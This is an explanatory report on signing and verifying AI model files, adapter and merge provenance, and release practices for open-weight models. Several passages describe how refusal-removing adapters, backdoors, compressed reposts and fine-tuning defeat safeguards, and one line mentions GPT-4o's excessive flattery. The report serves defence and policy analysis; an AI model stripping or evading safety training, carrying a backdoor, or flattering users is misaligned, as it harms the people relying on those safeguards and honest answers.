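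signature = Sign(private key, h)

Verify(public key, h, signature) = valid or invalid

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

The recipient still has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher, and the publisher has to keep the private key safe for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and receives a certificate that links a new key to it. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.

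Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list whose entries can't be changed or deleted. Recipients can check the log entry even after the certificate has expired. Publishers can also use the log to detect a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name, but only if someone monitors it. Securesign's *Model Transparency* advises signers to check the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

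### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has adapted these tools to AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the group's software on 4 April 2025. The specification for the signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), followed on 25 June.

A model is usually a folder that contains weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. OMS treats the folder as a unit:

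1. The publisher's software hashes each file, or each section of a very large file.
2. It lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, and the software saves the manifest and signature together in a separate small file.
4. The recipient's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model. Deleting the configuration file makes verification fail with "Signature mismatch", even though the weights are untouched. Signing the whole list also prevents someone from combining genuine weights from one version with a genuine configuration from another. If the publisher signed each file separately, every file in that combination would pass.

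A verification result is only as reliable as the software that produces it. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.0 of the command-line tool could report that verification had passed when it had failed. It also returned a success exit code, which automated systems rely on. Version 1.0.1 fixed the error.

The chipmaker NVIDIA, the clearest adopter of signing, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But NIM, its software for running models, automatically compares only checksums. To check the signature, users must download it and run a separate tool, as NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains. The instructions use a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as their example. A valid signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published the files, but it doesn't show that the weights are the ones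 Meta released.

Other adoption is more tentative. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle experimented with automatic signing at upload, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Red Hat offers the signing tool as a technology preview, which it last updated in April 2026, according to PyPI (2026). In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean, a contributor to the OpenSSF project, noted that Hugging Face did not sign uploads in 2025.

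Individual publishers on Hugging Face can still sign their own work, but few did in the past. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. That count predates OMS and covers an older signing method. No public figures appear to exist on how many people verify the signatures on the models they download.

### A base model, an adapter and a merge

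Suppose a developer signs an instruct model. The hash of the model's manifest identifies the whole model and begins with 7c1e. Another publisher trains an adapter on legal documents, adds a file that names 7c1e as the adapter's base, and signs the adapter's folder. A user downloads both, verifies both signatures, confirms that the base model's hash matches the one in that file, and merges them.

The merged weights form a new file with a new hash, so neither signature covers them. The user can sign the result, but recipients then have to trust the user as well as the two publishers. The table shows what the checks would reveal in four less straightforward cases.

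| What happened | Base model's signature | Adapter's signature | Base hash named by the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the base after signing | Fails | Passes | Does not match |
| The user loads the adapter on a newer version of the base | Passes | Passes | Does not match |
| The adapter weakens refusals | Passes | Passes | Matches |
| Someone compresses and reposts the merged model | Does not cover the new file | Does not cover the new file | Nothing to compare |

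**An altered base.** Verification detects changes to a signed base model wherever the user got the copy, so even an untrusted download site is safe to use. But an attacker can sign the altered model under another name or leave out the signature file, so the user has to know that the model should be signed and by whom. Verification also can't detect changes made before signing, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible and adding another signed statement at publication.

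When an adapter is applied to the wrong version of its base model, both sets of files are genuine, so only comparing the base hashes reveals the mismatch. In the case that Aharon and colleagues found, the adapter's configuration file correctly named Llama 3, but its public page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1. A behavioural test with ten short prompts did not reveal that the adapter harmed mathematical performance in a merge, because it changed the model's predictions no more than some correctly matched adapters did.

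Aharon and colleagues suggest hashing the base model as an additional check. Their hash covers the configuration and the first three weight files, so it would miss a change confined to a later file. Hashing every file would catch that change, but the hashes would also differ if someone saved identical weights in files of a different size. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that the adapter won't work, especially since some deltas work on a neighbouring version.

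A harmful adapter passes every signature check if it is exactly what its author published. CoSAI notes that signing does not in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) likewise warn in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors.

The signature makes it harder for the author to blame someone else for the harmful change. Users who discover the change can stop trusting that author, which is the remedy CoSAI envisages for false claims. This deters an established company more than it deters someone who can open a new account after each complaint.

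A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is up to date. If the developer publishes a safety patch, the old version's signature remains valid because its files have not changed. A company that verifies its model every day could still be running the version with the known weakness.

Compressing a model rewrites its weights, so the original signatures don't apply to the compressed copy. The person who posts the copy can sign it, and CoSAI recommends a new signature after every such change, but that signature identifies only the person who made the copy. Many of the modified models already in circulation are compressed copies. Someone who wants a model without refusals has little reason to care whether the original developer signed it, and ordinary software for running models will usually load it anyway. Signing protects people who check signatures and reject files that fail, but it doesn't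 stop anyone else from running a modified model.

### Signed statements about parents and tests

A publisher can sign other statements about a model. CoSAI describes provenance claims, about what went into a model and how it was made, and property claims, such as a test score. Each statement contains the model's hash, so if someone reuses it for a different model, the hash won't match.

A provenance claim for the legal adapter could identify the base model, training data and training software by their hashes. If the base later turned out to have a backdoor, users could search these records for every adapter and merge built on it.

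A laboratory could address safety more directly by signing a test result, such as a statement that a particular model refused 96 of 100 harmful requests and answered 94 of 100 harmless ones. An adapter has no refusal rate of its own, so a statement about an adapter would also need to identify the base model. Such statements wouldn't cover a compressed copy, which has different weights and may behave differently.

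The signature on such a statement proves that the laboratory made the claim, not that the claim is true. Recipients still have to decide whom to believe, and a result from an independent laboratory should count for more than one from the adapter's author. Claims about training are particularly hard to check afterwards. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that stores records during fine-tuning so that an auditor can verify the run later. With LoRA, it saves the unchanged base weights once and then only the small adapter matrices, but the intermediate signals take up as much space as in full fine-tuning. Such an audit can confirm how an adapter was trained, but not that it is harmless.

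Proposals differ on where to keep these statements. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues planned to add details such as training data and model version to the signature format itself. In a later proposal, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argued for separate signed files, because statements accumulate over a model's life and adding one should not invalidate the original signature. With separate files, a company's testing team could add its results months after release.

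Separate files are also easy to remove. Someone who reposts an adapter could keep its valid signature and delete an unfavourable test result, and the OMS check would still pass. The proposed answer is for recipients to require particular statements from particular signers. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that applies such rules before a model or adapter enters a company's systems. It would allow the file, block it, or quarantine it if evidence is missing. They have not yet reported how well the gate works in practice.

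### Checking a merge by repeating it

A recipient who has the signed base, the signed adapter and the exact recipe can repeat a merge and compare hashes. If they match, the recipient doesn't have to trust whoever did the original merge. This works because merging an adapter is arithmetic with no random steps, unlike training.

Rounding makes exact agreement difficult. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 0.5 is 0.50390625. Suppose two deltas each add 0.001 to a weight of 0.5. Someone who adds them one at a time and rounds after each step gets 0.5 both times, because 0.501 rounds back to 0.5. Someone who adds both before rounding gets 0.502, which rounds up to 0.50390625. Their files have different hashes, even though both people applied the same deltas honestly.

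The recipe therefore has to specify the number format, when to round, and the order of the steps. In *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026), changing the order of the inputs changed the merged delta by just under 0.2%. Exact agreement is possible when these details are fixed. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion weights, made by averaging two parent models in 32-bit numbers and converting the result back to the parents' format. Its developers then recalculated a sample of the weights and required it to match the saved file exactly. An outsider with the same parents and recipe could check the whole model this way.

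Without the recipe, a recipient can only estimate the ingredients. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, do this by sampling the same positions in the merged model and in each suspected ingredient. If b is the shared base, x₁ and x₂ are two ingredients and y is the merged model, they look for the proportions β₁ and β₂ that best satisfy

y − b ≈ β₁(x₁ − b) + β₂(x₂ − b)

For example, if the ingredients' deltas are (4, 0) and (0, 2) and the merged model's delta is (1, 1), the proportions are 0.25 and 0.5. The remaining 0.25 comes from the base.

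Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on Monarch-7B, a merge whose maker had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 but still labelled the case ambiguous, partly because two of the merged models had nearly identical deltas. The researchers describe such results as statistical consistency, not proof.

The method also needs a list of candidates. When the list omitted the true parent of a Monarch-7B descendant, the tool attributed 44% of the model to one of its grandparents. The method can therefore test a publisher's stated recipe, but it's less reliable at finding concealed ingredients.

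It does help with the compressed copy in the example. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a heavily compressed version of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its original, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. A recipient could therefore identify the base model even if the person who reposted it had removed every label. But at this level of compression, rounding errors look much like light fine-tuning, so the tool may be unable to tell whether someone made a small change to the model's refusals before compressing it.

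### Whether an adapter has to name its base

None of the schemes described here requires an adapter to identify its base by hash. OMS signs whatever files are in the folder. An adapter's configuration file usually gives the base model's name, and the signature prevents anyone from changing that name unnoticed, but OMS does not compare the name with the model on the user's computer. The matching hash in the example helped only because the publisher chose to add it and the user chose to check it.

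Hugging Face's label for a model's parent depends on what the uploader declares, and it is often missing. Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the site.

CoSAI comes closest to asking for a signed link between an adapter and its base model. It sets out three levels of maturity for organisations that sign models. The first covers the publisher's identity and the integrity of the files. The second adds signed links between a model and the models it depends on, which would include an adapter's base. The third adds detailed statements about training and testing, which software can check against an organisation's rules. These levels are recommendations, so an organisation can stop at the first.

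*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has the most detailed format for such links. It proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights to each of the model's answers. Each record contains the hash of the previous one. The draft calls for hashing the weights themselves in a fixed order, so dividing them into different files would not change the hash.

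The draft requires the record for a quantized copy to include the hash of its full-precision source and the rounding errors in each layer. Unusually large errors could reveal that someone altered the model during compression. A harmful change would not show up in them if it was no larger than ordinary rounding or was already in the source. The draft has no corresponding record for an adapter or a merge.

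It is also a long way from being a standard. Sharif is its only author, it is labeled a work in progress, and it was due to expire on 2 October 2026. But developers don't need a standard to record which base model an adapter was trained on. The training software already has the base model loaded, so it could calculate the model's hash and write it into the adapter's configuration file automatically. The software that loads the adapter could then warn the user if the recorded hash doesn't match that of the base model in use.

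## Release practices and what each would limit

Recording an adapter's base model helps users who want the right files. Other release practices are meant to limit accidents and misuse, and their value depends on who is using the model. A careless integrator builds a product on a downloaded model or adapter without testing it. An opportunistic user would misuse a weakened model but relies on someone else to make it. A determined modifier has the skill, hardware and patience to change the weights. Most practices affect one of these groups much more than the others, and nearly all of them burden legitimate users in some way.

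### Full checkpoints and by-products

A developer who has fixed a model can publish the complete new checkpoint or only the delta. Publishing the checkpoint does very little to hide the delta, since anyone with the old version can compute it by subtraction. The checkpoint's advantage is that it works by itself, so an integrator can't add it to the wrong base model, a common mistake with public adapters.

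Releasing a patch only as a full checkpoint inconveniences legitimate users. A full checkpoint is a much larger download than a small patch, and a company that has fine-tuned the old version can't switch to the new one without losing its own training. It has to extract the delta itself or fine-tune again, and its customers use the unpatched model in the meantime. A developer could avoid this by publishing the delta alongside the checkpoint, labelled with the hash of its base model. This would give an attacker no new information, because anyone with both checkpoints can already compute the delta.

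Publishing only an instruct model withholds the pretrained version, but Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen found in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) that several fine-tuned releases can be used together to recover it.

Some safety patches start from a model that researchers have weakened on purpose. Keeping that model private stops opportunistic users from simply downloading it, but some patches can reveal it anyway. RESTA's delta is exactly the difference between an aligned model and its weakened copy, so if the aligned model is public, publishing the delta lets anyone reconstruct the weakened copy. SafeGene trains an adapter and then drops some of its layers, which should reveal the weakened copy less precisely. Han and Takahashi's patch avoids the problem because it needs only an ordinary instruct model.

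Withholding one weakened copy of a popular small model achieves little when others are already online. It matters more for a large or recent model that nobody else has modified. Withholding the copy also prevents other researchers from checking how the patch was made, though the makers could share it privately with those who have a good reason to see it.

### Releasing in stages

Han and Takahashi plan to publish their code and evaluation software if a conference or journal accepts their paper. They will treat the finished adapters, and information about which layers they change, as security-sensitive. They intend to release those files with a misuse review and a statement of uses they are not intended for, partly because someone could combine several patches without authorisation.

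A determined modifier could recreate a small adapter from the published code, so the plan mainly delays opportunistic users. It also delays the integrators who most need a ready-made patch. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that nothing can make such edits to open weights cryptographically impossible, and don't claim their precautions eliminate misuse.

Staging is more useful for a whole new model, because the developer can still change its plans. Casper and colleagues describe beta tests and gated access, in which a small group uses the model first while the developer watches for unexpected uses and adjusts the safeguards. Such a trial could well reveal a fault that shows quickly, as GPT-4o's excessive flattery did, but probably not a weakness that takes outsiders months to find.

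A developer can also let people use a model without giving them all of it. In split deployment, some layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. Users might still reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there are few of them, and the constant communication between device and server slows the model down. A developer could instead publish an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing methods can handle models with at most tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

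Casper and colleagues treat these techniques as possible steps towards a full release. The techniques no longer restrict anyone once the complete weights are public. Until then, everyone outside the trial has to wait, including researchers and small companies.

### Testing the model that people will make

Developers typically test only the version of a model that they intend to publish. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit FAR.AI, argue that this misses what the model could do without its safeguards. They estimate its effective dangerous capability as

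capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly. Compliance measures how readily the model answers openly harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference between the model's capability with safeguards and without them.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 60% and complies with 10% of harmful requests, or 90% without its safeguards. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a capability of 0.06 with safeguards and 0.54 without them, a gap of 0.48. For a model with an accuracy of 40% and the same compliance rates, the gap is 0.32, so losing the same refusals matters more when the model is more accurate. In tests of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights, the gap widened with size. The measure is rough because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier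 than helping with a real attack, and a model that guesses among four answers would be right a quarter of the time.

Developers rarely test open-weight models before release by fine-tuning them for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, still described such tests as uncommon in July 2026 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

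The developer could also test a new release with popular public adapters and deltas made for the previous version, including some that weaken refusals. It would add each one to the new model, then measure responses to harmful and harmless requests, as well as general ability. The ordinary adapters are important because careless integrators will install them on the new model. For example, if a widely used medical adapter weakened refusals, the developer could warn the adapter's users or help produce a replacement before launch.

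The results would be less informative about deliberate modification. A successful transfer would show that an old change still works on the new release. A failed transfer would be weaker evidence that the release blocks the change, because the change might work at a different strength or be easy to make again. Casper and colleagues also note that testing every attack would take too many resources. Fine-tuning alone can vary in its data, length and step size, and a safeguard that withstands one version may fail against another.

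Testing prevents misuse only if the developer acts on the result, for example by postponing the release. The score without safeguards is more relevant to that decision. Testing requires computing power, and the developer also has to keep the weakened test models secure, since they are another by-product that an opportunistic user might want.

### Training versions further apart

Deltas tend to work best between closely related versions, so a developer might try to defeat old modifications by training each release to differ more from the last. This is an inference from the transfer experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it as a defence. The OLMo results suggest that changing the kind of training data would matter more than adding training steps. The changes would also have to affect the parts of the model that the old delta depends on.

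Greater distance between versions should make old deltas fit worse, but it would also break useful adapters, including safety patches. Some would fail without an error message, as the film-tagging adapters did. Their users would have a reason to stay on the old version, which would lengthen the patch gap. A determined modifier could repeat the work on the new release, and opportunistic users would only have to wait until someone published a new file.

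A developer could also reorder a model's internal units, which would leave its answers unchanged but make an old delta change the wrong weights. This would take little effort, but it would probably be easy to undo. If the two versions are otherwise closely related, someone with the weights of both should be able to match their units again. Most developers would do better to keep versions closely related and state which adapters work with each version.

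### Leaving less to unlock

Training a model to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Data filtering is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out by removing documents about it before pretraining. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning hazardous capabilities through fine-tuning than methods applied after pretraining did.

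Casper and colleagues find that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrower scientific topics or simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that filtering may prevent help with weapons development more effectively than it prevents offensive text. This is probably because a model needs a great deal of material to learn a scientific field, while a fluent model can learn to be rude or to stop refusing from a few examples. Filtering therefore won't stop a delta that removes refusals, but it can make the resulting model less dangerous in the filtered field.

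The results of filtering training data depend on how the developer does it. One attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers often publish too little detail to explain why results differ. Another filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. A developer may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. Subjects such as cybersecurity are especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

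Users can also supply information the filter removed. Casper and colleagues describe a model with no knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answers. They know of no tests comparing such a model's performance on complex real-world tasks with that of a model that had learned the subject.

Filtering training data could make deltas more worth reusing, because restoring a missing field of knowledge is much harder than removing refusals. This is also an inference, but it suggests that developers who filter their data should test old deltas that add knowledge as well as those that remove refusals.

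Tamper-resistant training tries to make unwanted abilities hard to restore after release. For example, a developer can simulate harmful fine-tuning during training and adjust the model so that such fine-tuning has less effect. Casper and colleagues report that the creators of these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the models, the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the independent results are less encouraging.

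Methods that withstand more fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even if a defence lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might overcome it in minutes for tens of dollars. It would slightly delay a determined modifier, and opportunistic users would wait for the modified model. Tamper resistance could be more useful against accidents. A careless integrator who fine-tunes briefly on harmless data isn't trying to defeat the safeguards, so modest resistance might be enough to preserve them.

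### What hosting sites could require

A hosting site can check an upload before anyone downloads it. The simplest useful rule would be to require every adapter to include its base model's hash, which the site could check against the model named on the adapter's page. This would take publishers almost no effort and prevent many mistakes by careless integrators. Sites could also ask uploaders to state whether they have changed a model's refusals, although dishonest uploaders would ignore the question.

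Screening for harmful models is much harder. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that violate their content policies, and that the number and variety of models make testing difficult. If 50 of every 1,000 uploaded models had their refusals removed, a screen with the same error rates as Hurtado's would flag 45 of them, along with about 105 harmless models. Deleting every flagged model would therefore hurt ordinary publishers more than the intended targets. A site would need people to review the flagged models and an appeals process for the reviewers' mistakes.

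Removing models mainly affects opportunistic users, who then have to look elsewhere. It removes the most copies when sites act against bulk redistributors. It does not affect a determined modifier who already has the weights.

### Whether an adapter's publisher is a provider

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the European Commission considers the developer, rather than the repository's host, to be the provider (*Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

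Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

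An ordinary adapter falls far below this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so if a developer pretrained a model on nine trillion tokens, someone fine-tuning it would reach the threshold at about three trillion. An adapter trained on 30 million tokens would use about a hundred-thousandth of that compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who fine-tune or otherwise modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

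The publisher of an adapter is therefore very unlikely to be a provider, even if the adapter removes refusals. The test based on computing power weighs against treating the publisher as a provider, though one could argue that such an adapter significantly changes a model's systemic risk. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also don't address other laws that might apply to a harmful adapter.

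A modifier who crosses the threshold only has to document the modification and its training data, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties for such models.

The Act requires more of the original developer. The Commission treats the developer's own updates, which would include a safety patch, as part of the same model. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's life. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change the risk. This seems to imply that developers should consider modifications below the threshold, which include almost all adapters, although the guidelines do not say so explicitly. One way to do this would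 be to test a release against known modifications.

The Act exempts some open-source models without systemic risk from certain documentation duties. A developer can verify users' identities before they download the model without losing this exemption, provided the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country. The licence can also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These measures may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but they do little to stop someone who gets a copy elsewhere and ignores the licence.

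### The case for openness

Every restriction on weights or deltas also affects people trying to make models safer. Lin and colleagues could study how fine-tuning transfers because Meta had published both pretrained and instruct versions of its models. CSULoRA needs both versions to correct an adapter, so withholding the pretrained model would also prevent that correction. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek-R1 enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

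Safety repair by third parties is especially valuable when the original developer no longer maintains the model or the model has passed between several parties. Han and Takahashi note that many organisations use public fine-tuned models without the original training recipe or the budget to repeat the safety training. These organisations can instead apply a patch made for a whole family of models. For high-risk uses, Han and Takahashi recommend measuring the model's behaviour with and without the patch before deciding whether to deploy it, but users can do this only if they have access to both versions.

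Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that open-weight models also distribute power and reduce reliance on single points of failure. They warn that keeping some models closed could significantly hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. People who run a model on their own hardware can keep their data private, which matters to a clinic with patient records.

These arguments are strongest for models that would do little harm even without refusals. If a model could substantially help with a serious attack, its trained refusals are a poor reason to consider release safe, because they are easy to remove. The developer should decide whether to publish the weights based on what a modified version could do. Once the weights are public, restricting patches and deltas does little to stop someone determined to modify the model, and it makes repair harder for everyone else.

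The table gives the likely effect of each practice on the three kinds of people, assuming that the full weights eventually become public. Several entries are inferences, because few of these practices have been tested directly.

| Practice | Careless integrator | Opportunistic user | Determined modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoints instead of deltas | Can't add the fix to the wrong base model | Little effect | Can calculate the delta from the old version |
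| Withholding weakened by-products | No direct effect | Has one fewer ready-made model | Can make another |
| Staged disclosure of a patch | Waits longer for a repair | Waits for the finished files | Can recreate a simple patch from public code |
| Staged release of a model | May receive a version with fewer faults | Has to wait | Has to wait |
| Testing against known modifications | Can receive warnings about harmful combinations | Affected only if the developer changes or delays the release | Affected only if the developer changes or delays the release |
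| Training versions further apart | Useful adapters may fail, sometimes without warning | Old files may fail until someone makes new ones | Repeats the work |
| Pretraining data filtering | Lost refusals expose less dangerous knowledge | Gets a less capable model in the filtered field | Has to restore the knowledge or supply it in the prompt |
| Tamper-resistant training | May keep safeguards through light fine-tuning | Waits for someone else to break them | Faces a delay, often a short one |
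| Hosting-site rules | Gets warnings about mismatched adapters | Finds fewer weakened models | Keeps existing copies |
| EU provider duties | Usually none for a small modification | None for simply using a model | Usually none below the computing threshold |
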